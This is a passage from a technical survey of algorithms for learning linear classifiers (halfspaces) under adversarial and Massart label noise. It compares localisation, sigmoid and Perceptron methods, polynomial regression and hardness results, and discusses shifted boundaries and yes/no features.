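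Econometricians face a similar choice of width when they smooth the number of correct predictions to estimate a linear threshold. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Estimation and Inference for Semi-parametric Binary Response Models*, narrow the width over several rounds, starting each round from the previous estimate. They start wide because a narrow smoother is not valid when the starting point is poor, then narrow the width because a wide smoother can't reach the best accuracy. Their method reaches the optimal statistical rate in about log log n rounds for n examples. They can let the width go to zero as n grows because they assume random noise, but doing so would be unsafe against an adversary.

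The same warm start saves examples here. If w starts at an angle of order σ from w\* and opt is also at most of order σ, then L_σ starts at order σ instead of near ½. The first term of the descent bound shrinks in proportion, so a run needs only order d/σ steps. If the widest run produces a good vector, the whole sequence takes Õ(d/ε) training examples. The learner still has to choose each starting vector on held-out data and keep the earlier candidates, in case a later width is too narrow.

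These refinements leave the error guarantee at O(opt) + ε. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) still lists the 2020 method among the state-of-the-art algorithms with this guarantee for Gaussian inputs.

### Signs of failure

If the held-out error differs sharply between starts at the same width, some runs have probably stopped at a bad stationary point. In the thin-strip trap, a trapped run has an error of about 25% and a successful one about 1%. With 10,000 held-out examples, the standard error is below half a percentage point, which is small enough to tell them apart. The remedy is a wider sigmoid. In high dimensions, several random starts are a useful check because they approach w\* from many directions and will usually miss a trap built around one vector. Similar errors across starts do not prove success, because all the runs may have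 stopped at the same bad point.

A run that barely moves w suggests that σ is too small for the sample. With σ = 0.001, d = 100 and the step size 5σ²/d, a million clean Gaussian examples turn w by less than one degree. A random start in 100 dimensions is nearly at right angles to w\*, so the held-out error stays near 50%. Larger steps do not help, because w then wanders at random, driven by the few examples close to its boundary. The learner can check whether σ is too small by comparing the first and last vectors of a run and counting the examples that came within 4σ of the boundary.

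If the method returns a halfspace that matches the one from logistic regression, σ may be too large. As shown earlier, a very wide sigmoid does hardly better than the logistic loss under far-point noise, so agreement at the widest setting is normal. If the two still agree at narrower widths and the held-out error does not improve, the noise may be of a kind that does not change the direction of the logistic minimiser, such as uniform flips on Gaussian inputs.

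## Other routes to low error, and the best error that can be reached quickly

The lower bound for convex losses applies only to solving a single convex problem over linear scores. Some methods reach O(opt) + ε by solving a sequence of convex problems and changing the examples or their weights in between. Others minimise a convex loss over polynomials and reach opt + ε, but their running time grows very quickly as ε shrinks. There is good evidence that this is true of every algorithm that reaches opt + ε.

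### Localisation

Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, showed that the hinge loss can reach O(opt) + ε if the learner applies it repeatedly to a narrowing band of inputs. Suppose that the current unit vector w₀ is at an angle of at most θ from w\*. One round has three steps:

1. Keep only the examples with |⟨w₀, x⟩| ≤ b.
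2. Among vectors w of length at most 1 and within distance r of w₀, minimise the average of max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩/τ) over the examples kept.
3. Rescale the result to length 1.

The lengths b, r and τ are fixed multiples of θ, with τ much smaller than b. Each round at least halves the bound on the angle, so the next round can use lengths half as large, and about log₂(1/ε) rounds are enough. The starting vector must make an acute angle with w\*. Since either a vector or its negative does, the learner can run the method from both.

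Learning inside the band works because two halfspaces at a small angle disagree mainly on inputs near their boundaries. With Gaussian inputs and b = 2θ, the band contains 98% of the inputs on which w₀ and w\* disagree. To halve the angle, the learner therefore needs only a small constant error rate κ inside the band, however small θ is.

The proof that the hinge loss achieves this rate first bounds the loss of w\* on correct labels, then the effect of wrong ones. With correct labels, w\* has a positive loss only on inputs within τ of its boundary. Few inputs in the band are that close, so its average loss is at most κ/6. Flipping a label changes the loss of w by at most 2|⟨w, x⟩|/τ. Because w stays within r of w₀, the mean square of ⟨w, x⟩ over the band is of order r² + b². If a share p of the labels in the band is wrong, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality they change the average loss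 by at most order √p·√(r² + b²)/τ, which is a constant times √p. For small enough p, the minimiser's average loss on the correct labels is at most κ. The hinge loss is at least 1 on each mistake, so the minimiser's error rate in the band is also at most κ.

Bounding the error by the loss gave a very loose result for logistic regression on the whole distribution. That looseness matters little here, because each round only has to reach a constant error rate.

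As noted earlier, the band must not become much narrower than opt, because the wrong labels could all lie inside it. For Gaussian inputs, opt = 1% and b = 2θ:

| Angle θ | Share of inputs in the band | Largest possible share of wrong labels in the band |
|---|---|---|
| 23° | 58% | 1.7% |
| 5.7° | 16% | 6.3% |
| 2.9° | 8.0% | 13% |
| 1.4° | 4.0% | 25% |
| 0.7° | 2.0% | 50% |

The learner has to stop while p is still below some constant, so the final angle is of order opt. This also avoids the factor √log(1/opt), which arises when wrong labels are rare and distant. Wrong labels are not rare inside the last band, so the corresponding factor √log(1/p) is a constant.

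On the far-point noise with ν = 1%, take a band with b = 0.1 around a vector close to w\*, and let τ = 0.05. The hinge minimiser on this band is 0.07 degrees from w\* and has an error of 1.04%, compared with 1.9% on all the data. Only 0.5% of the inputs in this thin band lie beyond the radius Z, compared with 2% of all inputs.

### How the band compares with the sigmoid

The sigmoid also gives most weight to inputs near the current boundary, but its weights change with every update of w. Localisation fixes the weights for a whole round, which makes each round a convex problem. But it needs a schedule for b, r and τ whose constants aren't explicit in the theory, and every round must succeed for the next band to be in the right place. The sigmoid method has one width, and its guarantee doesn't depend on the path w takes during training. It also covers well-behaved marginals with polynomial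 tails, whereas Awasthi and colleagues assume an isotropic log-concave marginal.

Localisation is better when labels are hard to obtain, because the learner can draw unlabelled inputs and request labels only for those in the band. In the moderation example, moderators would review only the posts near the current classifier's boundary. In the original analysis, the learner needs about d² labels per round, and a later refinement reduces this to about d. The total number of labels grows only as log(1/ε), although the number of unlabelled inputs still grows polynomially in 1/ε.

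The method also extends to an adversary who can change the inputs as well as the labels. A single mislabelled input very close to the boundary but extremely far out along it could dominate the hinge loss. To prevent this, Awasthi and colleagues give the examples weights between 0 and 1 before each round, chosen to keep the variance small in every direction near w₀. The method then tolerates a noise rate of the same order as before.

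Later work replaced the hinge minimisation in each round with Perceptron updates, which take little computation. In *Revisiting Perceptron*, Yan and Zhang (2017) assume inputs are uniform on the unit sphere and use only those with b/2 ≤ ⟨w, x⟩ ≤ b. If the label is −1, they update w to w − 2⟨w, x⟩x, which reflects w in the plane perpendicular to x and so preserves its length. They point out that the update is also a stochastic gradient step on a non-convex ramp, which rises from 0 to 1 as the margin falls from −b/2 to −b. The method runs in time Õ(d²/ε), but opt has to be smaller than ε by a factor of about log d.

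Shen (2021) removes that factor in *On the Power of Localized Perceptron for Label-Optimal Learning of Halfspaces* and allows any isotropic log-concave marginal. The method reaches error O(opt) + ε with Õ(d/ε) examples, though Shen notes that the earlier online methods, including the sigmoid method, run faster.

### Two convex problems instead of many

Ji and colleagues reduce the number of convex problems to two. Logistic regression first gives a unit vector v whose angle φ to w\* is of order √opt, up to a logarithm and a term for ε. The learner then starts from v and minimises the Perceptron loss max(0, −y⟨w, x⟩) over the vectors with

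⟨w, v⟩ ≥ 1.

The Perceptron loss lacks the asymmetry term that can make logistic regression's error as large as √opt. But this loss is zero at w = 0, so the learner needs a constraint that excludes short vectors. Requiring ‖w‖ ≥ 1 would make the problem non-convex. The learner can instead require ⟨w, v⟩ ≥ 1, which defines a convex set and implies ‖w‖ ≥ 1.

The constraint affects the answer very little. To satisfy it, w\* must have length 1/cos φ, which exceeds 1 by about φ²/2. For bounded inputs, the Perceptron loss of w\* at unit length is of order opt, so the extra length adds only order φ²·opt, or at most order (opt + ε)². Combining this with the earlier bounds on the noise and turning terms shows that a minimiser at angle θ from w\* satisfies

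c·θ² ≤ B·θ·opt + K·(opt + ε)²

for constants c and K, where B bounds the length of the inputs. So θ is O(opt + ε). A first direction accurate to √opt is good enough because only the square of its angle enters the bound.

Each step of the second phase uses one fresh example. If w misclassifies it, the learner adds a small multiple of yx to w. If ⟨w, v⟩ then falls below 1, the learner adds a multiple of v to restore the constraint. For well-behaved marginals with sub-exponential tails, Õ(d/ε²) examples are enough for both phases, and the best iterate has expected error O(opt·log(1/opt)) + ε. For bounded inputs, this improves to O(opt) + ε.

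The gain depends on why logistic regression failed. On the four-part distribution with strips along the boundary, logistic regression has an error of about 270 times opt at opt = 10⁻⁶. The second phase moves the angle to about 3.3·opt, which reduces the error to about 2.1 times opt. With Gaussian inputs, however, the second phase changes nothing. The average Perceptron loss is then

½·(0.798·‖w‖ − ⟨w, m⟩), where m = E[yx],

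and v already points along m. Among vectors with ⟨w, v⟩ ≥ 1, this loss is lowest at w = v. Under far-point noise with ν = 1%, the error therefore stays at 2.6%. Ji and colleagues left open whether a small fixed number of convex problems can reach O(opt) + ε.

### Reweighted losses for Massart noise

With a margin, a guarantee is possible under Massart noise without any assumption on the density of the inputs. Suppose ‖x‖ ≤ 1, every input is at least γ from the boundary of w\*, and each label flips with probability η(x) ≤ η. Minimising a single convex loss can still fail under these conditions, but two papers from 2025 give algorithms that avoid this failure by changing the loss at every step.

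Both papers use the LeakyReLU loss,

(1[sign⟨w, x⟩ ≠ y] − η)·|⟨w, x⟩|,

where 1[…] is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The loss is convex in w, but inputs far from the boundary have too much influence. Dividing by |⟨w, x⟩| would remove this influence and leave the misclassification error minus η, which is not convex. Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025), in *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, divide instead by max(|⟨v, x⟩|, γ/2), where v is the current vector and stays fixed while they differentiate with respect to w. Each loss in the sequence is then convex, and at w = v it nearly equals the non-convex one.

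Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, independently arrived at almost the same method, which they call the Perspectron. Starting from w = 0, it takes a fresh example at each step and updates

w ← w − λ·g, where g = ((1 − 2η)·sign⟨w, x⟩ − y)·x/(|⟨w, x⟩| + γ).

Every example moves w towards its own label. With η = 0.1, the multiplier on x is nine times as large when w disagrees with the label as when it agrees.

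A short calculation shows why this works. Let a = |⟨w, x⟩| and a\* = |⟨w\*, x⟩|, so that a\* ≥ γ. Averaged over the label of x, the product ⟨g, w − w\*⟩ is

- 2(η − η(x))·(a\* − a)/(a + γ) if w and w\* agree on x,
- 2(1 − η − η(x))·(a\* + a)/(a + γ) if they disagree.

In both cases this is at least twice the amount by which w's error rate at x exceeds η. If err(w) ≥ η + ε, the overall average is at least 2ε. Since g has length at most 2/γ, a step of size λ = εγ²/2 reduces the expected squared distance to w\* by at least (εγ)². The squared distance starts at 1, so the error cannot be expected to stay above η + ε for more than 1/(εγ)² steps.

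The number of examples doesn't depend on the dimension and is 1/(γε)² up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/(γ⁴ε³) for the best earlier method that returned a halfspace. In the earlier four-point example, where η = 10% and γ = 0.02, the halfspace that minimizes the logistic loss mislabels half of the data. Misclassifying just one of the four points gives an error of 30%, so to meet a guarantee with ε below 20%, the learner must find the true labels, which takes on the order of 60,000 examples.

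The guarantee is weak because it bounds the error in terms of η rather than opt. If 10% of the inputs have a flip probability of 30% and the rest have none, opt is 3% but the guarantee is 30% + ε. Diakonikolas and Zarifis cite strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on η + ε in general. With a well-behaved marginal, the sigmoid method does better and recovers w\*. The proof also requires every flip probability to stay below η, so it doesn't cover adversarial noise.

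### Reaching opt + ε with polynomials

A constant-factor guarantee is of little use when opt is large. With a factor of 2.8, the bound exceeds one half once opt is above 18%. The polynomial regression of Kalai and colleagues reaches error opt + ε. It finds the polynomial P of degree at most r that minimises the average of |P(x) − y|, then predicts sign(P(x) − a), using the threshold a that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. This minimisation is convex because P(x) is linear in the coefficients of P.

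Suppose a polynomial q in one variable approximates the sign function, with q(⟨w\*, x⟩) differing from sign⟨w\*, x⟩ by at most 2ε on average. A wrong label differs from the prediction of w\* by 2, so q(⟨w\*, x⟩) has an average loss of at most 2·opt + 2ε. The fitted P does at least as well. If we draw a threshold a uniformly from [−1, 1], then sign(P(x) − a) differs from y with probability at most |P(x) − y|/2. The average error over thresholds is therefore at most opt + ε, so the best threshold also has error at most opt + ε.

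The running time depends on the polynomial's degree. Later analysis reduced the required degree for Gaussian inputs from order 1/ε⁴ to order 1/ε², which gives a running time of d^(O(1/ε²)). Even so, if the hidden constant is 1, ε = 0.1 requires degree 100, and a polynomial of that degree in only ten dimensions has 4.7 × 10¹³ coefficients. Kalai and colleagues showed that the approach also works for any log-concave marginal, in time polynomial in d for each fixed ε. *Weighted Polynomial Approximations* (2014) still described the approach as essentially the only known technique for this target in high dimension.

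Like other flexible models, the polynomial may fit some of the wrong labels, which helps only if the learner wants to predict new labels that contain the same errors.

### A factor as close to 1 as desired

Daniely (2014), in *A PTAS for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, combines polynomials with localisation to reach error (1 + μ)·opt + ε for any μ > 0 when the inputs are uniform on the sphere. The result also applies to Gaussian inputs, because rescaling an input to unit length doesn't change which side of a homogeneous boundary it is on.

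The method first uses localisation to find a vector w with error O(opt). Outside a band around the boundary of w, w and w\* disagree on at most a ½·μ·opt fraction of the inputs, so the learner keeps the predictions of w there. With coordinates scaled to variance 1, the band's width is of order opt·√log(1/μ). Inside the band, the learner runs polynomial regression. The band contains so few inputs that an excess error rate of order μ/√log(1/μ) within it adds only another ½·μ·opt to the overall error.

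The required degree is of order log³(1/μ)/μ², which doesn't depend on opt. Suppose that opt = 1% and the target error is 1.1%. Ignoring constants, polynomial regression on all the data needs ε = 0.001 and a degree of about 1,000,000, while Daniely's method has μ = 0.1 and needs a degree of about 1,200. The running time of Daniely's method is polynomial in d for each fixed μ, but even a degree of 1,200 is far too high for practical use.

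### Getting a halfspace back

Both polynomial methods return something more complicated than a halfspace. A method is called proper if its output belongs to the class it is compared against. *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2021) gave the first proper method for reaching error opt + ε with Gaussian inputs, and a proper version of the (1 + μ)·opt scheme for homogeneous halfspaces.

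*Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* improved the running time for opt + ε in May 2026. Its method uses a polynomial only to find a small set of directions to search, and it fits that polynomial with the logistic loss. It minimises

E[ln(1 + e^(−yP(x)))] + E[P(x)²]/128 + c·ε^(3/2)·tr(M^(1/2)), where M = E[∇P(x)∇P(x)ᵀ],

over polynomials of degree of order 1/ε². Eigenvectors of M with large eigenvalues are directions in which P varies strongly. The method takes the subspace spanned by those with eigenvalues of at least order ε². It then tries a fine grid of halfspaces whose weight vectors lie in that subspace and returns the one with the fewest mistakes on fresh data.

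The last term of the objective keeps the subspace small. The zero polynomial has an objective value of ln 2, so at the minimum tr(M^(1/2)) is at most of order ε^(−3/2). Each selected direction contributes at least order ε to this trace, so there are at most order ε^(−5/2) of them. The grid search therefore takes time (1/ε)^(O(1/ε^2.5)), and fitting the polynomial takes d^(O(1/ε²)). The 2021 method needed d^(O(1/ε⁴)) + (1/ε)^(O(1/ε⁶)), because it used the squared loss, which requires polynomials of degree 1/ε⁴. The logistic loss has a bounded slope, so a cruder approximation of the sign function is enough.

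### Evidence that the running times are necessary

No one has proved unconditionally that reaching opt + ε takes this long. The evidence is lower bounds for a restricted type of algorithm and results that assume some other problem is hard.

| Inputs | Assumption | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | The algorithm uses only statistical queries | opt + ε in less than d^(Ω(1/ε²)) time |
| Gaussian | Worst-case lattice problems are hard | opt + ε in less than d^(Ω̃(1/ε^(2−β))) time, for any β > 0 |
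| Gaussian, homogeneous halfspaces | Learning With Errors takes nearly exponential time | opt + 1/(log d)^(1/2+c) in polynomial time, for any c > 0 |
| Uniform on the sphere | Learning sparse parities is hard | opt + ε in time polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Arbitrary | A variant of Feige's hypothesis on random 3SAT formulas | Error below ½ − 1/d^c in polynomial time, for any c > 0, even when opt goes to zero |

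A statistical-query algorithm receives estimates of averages over the distribution, each with a small error, instead of individual examples. Gradient methods on an average loss can work this way, so the bound covers a large share of practical algorithms. It doesn't cover all of them. Gaussian elimination, for example, solves some problems that are hard for statistical queries.

Lower bounds based on cryptographic assumptions apply to every type of algorithm. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) assumes that problems such as approximating the shortest vector in a lattice within polynomial factors are hard in the worst case. This assumption is better supported than the earlier hypotheses about random instances, and the lower bound it gives for Gaussian inputs nearly matches the one for statistical query algorithms. The same assumption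 also implies hardness for arbitrary inputs.

Earlier cryptographic bounds for Gaussian inputs mostly needed halfspaces with shifted boundaries, so homogeneous halfspaces might have been easier. In April 2026, Huang and Juba ruled this out for the polynomial-time target in the table, assuming that no algorithm solves the Learning With Errors problem in time 2^(d^(1−δ)) for any constant δ > 0. In that problem, one receives random vectors x and numbers y, with all arithmetic modulo q, and must tell whether y equals ⟨s, x⟩ plus small noise for some secret vector s or is purely random.

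They use a version of the problem with Gaussian inputs and turn each y into a label of +1 or −1. If there is a secret vector, then apart from noise, the labels alternate in stripes perpendicular to it. A homogeneous halfspace in the secret direction is right slightly more than half the time, because the Gaussian density is highest near the origin, so the nearest stripes count most. If y is random, no halfspace does better than random guessing. A learner whose error is close enough to opt would distinguish the two cases.

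These hard instances are consistent with the constant-factor guarantees because the construction makes opt only slightly less than one half, so an error of 2·opt is trivial to achieve. The result limits approximation schemes, since (1 + μ)·opt is at most opt + μ/2. If the assumption holds, no polynomial-time method can make both μ and ε smaller than about 1/√log d. The bound is asymptotic and is of little use for judging a particular data set. With a million features, 1/√ln d is still 0.27.

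Learning is much harder with arbitrary inputs. Yan and Zhang cite a 2016 theorem by Daniely for the last row of the table. The theorem applies to methods with any kind of output, whereas the earlier NP-hardness result applies only to methods that return a halfspace.

### Which method for which target

The table omits logarithmic factors from the sample counts and running times. Except in the row for reweighted LeakyReLU losses, the noise is adversarial.

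| Method | Error | Examples | Running time | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid objective | O(opt) + ε | d/ε⁴ | Polynomial | Well-behaved | Halfspace |
| Localised hinge loss | O(opt) + ε | Polynomial, with about d·log(1/ε) labels | Polynomial | Isotropic log-concave | Halfspace |
| Localised Perceptron (Yan and Zhang) | About opt·log d + ε | d/ε | d²/ε | Uniform on the sphere | Halfspace |
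| Localised Perceptron (Shen) | O(opt) + ε | d/ε | Polynomial | Isotropic log-concave | Halfspace |
| Logistic, then Perceptron loss | O(opt·log(1/opt)) + ε | d/ε² | Polynomial | Well-behaved, sub-exponential tails | Halfspace |
| Reweighted LeakyReLU losses | η + ε, Massart noise only | 1/(γε)² | d/(γ²ε⁴) for the Perspectron | Length at most 1, margin γ | Halfspace |
| Localisation with polynomials | (1 + μ)·opt + ε | Polynomial in d^(log³(1/μ)/μ²) and 1/ε | Same form as examples | Uniform on the sphere | Halfspace outside a band, polynomial inside |
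| Polynomial regression | opt + ε | d^(O(1/ε²)) | d^(O(1/ε²)) | Gaussian | Polynomial threshold |
| Polynomial, then subspace search | opt + ε | d^(O(1/ε²)) | d^(O(1/ε²)) + (1/ε)^(O(1/ε^2.5)) | Gaussian | Halfspace |

When the noise is adversarial and opt is small, O(opt) + ε is a realistic target for the error. The sigmoid objective suits a learner who already has labels or whose inputs have heavy tails, while localisation suits one who needs to use few labels. The two-phase method suits cases where a logistic regression solver is already available and the density of the inputs changes sharply near the boundary, but it doesn't help against far-point noise on Gaussian inputs. If label errors are independent and the data have a margin, the reweighted LeakyReLU losses work in any dimension and need no assumption on the density.

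When opt is 20% or more, only a guarantee close to opt + ε is informative, and the methods that provide one are impractical beyond a few dimensions. In the plane, trying every split of the sample by a line is simpler than using those methods. In higher dimensions, a learner can still run the faster methods and compare their results on held-out data, but without a useful guarantee.

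## Shifted boundaries, other inputs, and how to check the conditions

The sigmoid method's guarantee applies when the boundary passes through the origin and the inputs have a well-behaved density. In practice, one class may be rare, which shifts the boundary away from the origin, and features may be counts or yes/no answers, which have no density. A 2026 reduction removes the need for the boundary to pass through the origin when the inputs are log-concave. The density condition is harder to relax. With no assumption on the inputs, the sigmoid objective can have bad local minima even when every label is correct. Some algorithms therefore test the data for the properties they need and return no answer if a test fails.

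### Why a rare class causes trouble

If moderators find 1% of posts unacceptable and the inputs are standard Gaussian, the best boundary lies 2.33 from the origin. Adding a constant feature to every input makes the halfspace homogeneous in d + 1 dimensions, but the lemma on stationary points doesn't apply because the enlarged inputs all lie in a hyperplane and so have no density in that space.

Inputs are also scarce near such a boundary. The Gaussian density at distance 2.33 is one fifteenth of its value at the origin, so a thin strip there contains a fifteenth as many inputs as a strip of the same width through the origin, and an adversary needs far fewer wrong labels to fill it.

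Training only on a region where the two classes are balanced is a possible remedy, but it can raise the noise rate. Let p be the share of inputs on the rare side, and suppose the region holds 4p of the data, which is 4% here. If all the wrong labels lie in that region, the noise rate inside it is 25 times opt. In general, conditioning on a region of mass proportional to p can multiply the noise rate by a factor of order 1/p.

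If a learner's error inside the region is C times the noise rate there, those mistakes make up 4% × 25 × C·opt = C·opt of all the data, so the amplification cancels. But the learner has seen no examples from the other 96%, and its boundary might cut through the dense middle of the distribution.

For Gaussian inputs, Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues had solved the problem directly by 2022, with an error of O(opt) + ε for any shift. They run online gradient descent on a sequence of non-convex surrogates instead of one fixed objective. For general log-concave inputs, the best earlier proper method had an error of roughly √opt. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* closes this gap by reducing the shifted problem to the homogeneous one and solving that with the sigmoid objective.

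### Reducing a shifted boundary to a centred one

Let H be the rare side of the best halfspace, and call its label +1. The algorithm tries both labels. If opt is at least a fixed fraction α of p, the algorithm can predict −1 everywhere, with error at most p + opt ≤ (1 + 1/α)·opt. If p is much smaller than ε, the same prediction has error less than opt + ε. Otherwise, opt is a small fraction of p, and the reduction has five steps.

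The first step estimates the mean and covariance of the inputs in H. The learner sees only which examples are labelled +1, and a fraction of up to order opt/p of these may lie outside H. A few distant outliers could badly distort an ordinary average, so the learner uses a robust estimator, which works when fourth moments are suitably bounded. Log-concave distributions meet this condition, and a log-concave distribution restricted to a halfspace is still log-concave.

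The learner then shifts and rescales the inputs so that the rare side has mean zero and identity covariance. In these coordinates, written Z, the boundary lies at a distance a from the origin. However small p is, a is at least 1 and at most an absolute constant. For Gaussian inputs, a is 1.32 when the classes are balanced and 1.09 when p = 1%.

The second step finds a region in which H is no longer rare, by minimising

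L(v) = E[max(0, 1 + ⟨v, Z⟩)]

over vectors v of bounded length. This is a hinge loss, but it doesn't use the labels, so wrong labels can affect it only through the estimated coordinates. Let n be the unit normal that points into H. At v = n/a, the loss is zero outside H and averages 1 inside it, because Z has mean zero there, so L(v) = p. The gradient at this v is the average of Z counted only over H, which is also zero. Since L is convex, p is its minimum.

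With estimated coordinates, the learner gets a v whose loss is at most a constant times p. Every input with ⟨v, Z⟩ ≥ −1/2 has a loss of at least 1/2, so the fraction of such inputs is also at most a constant times p. They include at least 1/e (37%) of the rare side, because every halfspace that contains the mean of a log-concave distribution has at least that fraction of the mass. The learner then lowers the threshold until the region above it, called K, has mass equal to a fixed multiple of p. With exact estimates, Gaussian inputs and p = 1%, a region of mass 4p is everything beyond 1.75 in the direction of n, and a quarter of its mass is in H.

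In the third step, the learner moves the origin onto the boundary. Each class makes up a substantial share of the data in K, so the learner can estimate both means robustly. The means lie on opposite sides of the boundary, each at least a constant distance from it, so the segment between them crosses it. The learner places a fine grid of points on this segment and tries each as the new origin. If a grid point lies within τ of the crossing, the halfspace through it parallel to the best boundary differs from H only in a strip of width τ. Log-concavity helps again because a density bounded below around both means is also bounded below along the segment between them.

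The fourth step runs the sigmoid method at every grid point over a range of widths. The method still works on the translated inputs because the paper's version of the stationary-point lemma doesn't require the inputs to have mean zero or identity covariance.

The last step applies the learned halfspace h to the whole space. If h and H differ on a fraction r of K, and r is below a fixed constant, then they differ on at most a fraction C·p·r of all inputs. The proof first uses the small disagreement inside K to show that the normal and offset of h are within order r of those of H. It then bounds the mass between the two boundaries, including the part outside K. The logarithm of the density is concave along every line, so the density's values inside H limit how fast it can rise on the other side.

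The noise rate in K is at most of order opt/p, so r is of order opt/p + ε. Multiplying by p gives O(opt) + ε. r must be small for this to work. In the Gaussian example, a classifier that always predicts +1 is wrong on 75% of K but on 99% of all inputs, which is far more than a small multiple of p·r.

The result covers every log-concave density on R^d with unknown mean and covariance, including the uniform distribution on a square. The paper doesn't specify the constant in O(opt) or optimise the exponents in the running time. Because the method combines robust moment estimation, a grid of origins and a grid of widths, the result is mainly evidence that a shifted boundary is not a fundamental obstacle. When neither class is rare, the first two steps are unnecessary.

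### Yes/no features

When each feature is either present or absent, as with hashtags, the inputs lie at the corners of a hypercube, {−1, +1}^d. A narrow sigmoid can have almost no gradient at those corners, as in the earlier example with the four corners of a square.

*A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first method for uniform inputs on the hypercube whose running time is polynomial in both d and 1/ε. The method allows a shifted boundary and uses two convex surrogates.

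The method relies on the fact that, once a limited number of large weights are set aside, every halfspace on the hypercube either has remaining weights of roughly comparable size or is close to a halfspace that uses only the large weights. To find the features with large weights, the learner estimates E[yx_i] for each feature and keeps the k features whose estimates are largest in absolute value. It then handles both cases and uses fresh data to choose between the results.

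In the first case, the combined score of the many small weights is nearly Gaussian. So given only the k selected features, the label behaves as if it were random, and its average is a known S-shaped function of those features' score. The learner fits the large weights with a "matching" loss, a convex loss built for that curve. This fit needs so few examples that, with high probability, none is wrongly labelled.

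For the small weights, the learner minimises the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y⟨v, x⟩/ε), after discarding inputs on which the large weights already decide the prediction. When there are no large weights and the boundary passes through the origin, this step alone guarantees an error of at most

(C/ε)·log(1/ε)·opt + C·ε

relative to the best unit vector v with (v₁⁴ + … + v_d⁴)^(1/2) ≤ ε. With equal weights on 100 features, the left-hand side of that condition is 0.1. If the condition allows ε ≈ √opt, the bound is of order √opt·log(1/opt), about the rate that the soft-margin argument gave for logistic regression.

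In the other case, where the large weights suffice, the learner uses a linear program to find a halfspace on the k features that fits a small sample exactly.

Setting aside the large weights makes the overall guarantee much weaker, at O(opt^(1/25)) + ε. Even with a hidden constant of 1, the bound is below one half only when opt is under 3 × 10⁻⁸, and guaranteeing an error of 10% would require opt = 10⁻²⁵. Chandrasekaran and colleagues think the exponent can be improved. They also cite an earlier proof that no method based only on the averages E[yx_i] can reach an error polynomial in opt on the hypercube. Plain averaging does nearly as well as any convex loss on Gaussian inputs, but this proof makes it a poor choice on the hypercube. Real yes/no features are correlated and rarely balanced, which the theorem doesn't allow.

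### Arbitrary inputs

Without any condition on the inputs, the sigmoid objective can trap a learner even when all labels are correct. In one example, 75% of the data lies at (0.25, 0.2) with label −1 and 25% lies at (0.25, 0.6) with label +1. The vector (−0.8, 0.6) classifies both points correctly, while w = (1, 0) predicts +1 for both. The two points are equally far from the boundary of w, so the sigmoid gives every example the same weight. The first point pulls w in one direction with strength 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, and the second pulls it in the opposite direction with strength 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. The gradient at w is therefore zero for every sigmoid width.

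At σ = 0.1 this stationary point is a local minimum. Gradient descent with small steps converges to it from any start within about 28 degrees of it on one side or 37 degrees on the other. Reversing the sign of w reduces the error from 75% to 25%, but the best halfspace has no errors.

As noted earlier, every loss has bad stationary points on some marginal, and two points are enough to show this for many losses. If a smooth loss of the normalised margin is decreasing at both 0.25 and −0.25, it gives both points positive weight, and we can always choose their shares of the data so that their contributions to the gradient cancel at w. Diakonikolas and colleagues also used two points equally far from the learned boundary in their 2019 paper on Massart noise.

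The number of bad minima can also be very large. In 1996 Auer, Herbster and Warmuth proved that a single neuron with a logistic output, trained with squared loss, can have a number of local minima that grows exponentially with the dimension. Suppose every input lies on a coordinate axis. Each example then involves only one weight, and the total loss is a sum of one-variable functions. If each of these functions has two local minima, a neuron with 30 weights has more than a billion. The count doesn't carry over directly to the sigmoid objective here, because that objective ignores the length of the weight vector, whereas their neuron's weight vector can have any length.

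If the noise is Massart, a learner can still get a guarantee for arbitrary inputs by giving up on a single halfspace. In 2003 it was an open question whether an efficient learner could get below 49% error when the noise was only 1%, and Diakonikolas and colleagues answered it in 2019 with an error of η + ε. They minimise the LeakyReLU loss from the previous section, with η replaced by a slightly larger λ. Its average over the label at x is

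(err(w, x) − λ)·|⟨w, x⟩|, with λ = η + ε,

where err(w, x) is the probability that w misclassifies x. If the inputs have length at most 1 and a margin, the true halfspace has a negative average loss, so the minimiser does too. The minimiser may still make many mistakes overall. But integrating

E[(err(w, x) − λ); |⟨w, x⟩| ≥ T]

over all thresholds T from 0 to 1 gives back the average loss. Since that is negative, at least one threshold T makes the expression negative, and w has an error rate below λ on the inputs at least T from its boundary. The learner classifies those inputs with w, removes them, and repeats the procedure on the rest. The result is a list of halfspaces, each with its own threshold. Without a margin, the method first removes outliers to create a weaker version of one.

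Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that replacing LeakyReLU with another convex loss in this scheme cannot bring the error below order η. The earlier hardness results showed that learning is intractable with any loss when an adversary chooses which labels are wrong and the inputs can follow any distribution.

### When the hinge loss is enough

Stronger assumptions can make non-convex losses unnecessary. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Zeng and Shen, 2026) follows work from 2020 and 2025 in assuming both a margin and dense clusters of inputs. Under these conditions, minimising a hinge loss once can bring the error on correct labels below any chosen ε while the noise rate stays fixed.

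They assume that the clean inputs come from an equal mixture of at most 64 log-concave clusters, each with variance at most 1/d in every direction. Every clean input must also be at least

γ = 8·(ln(1/ε) + 1)/√d

from the true boundary, and the cluster means must be within 2γ of the origin. The adversary may replace examples entirely, inputs included.

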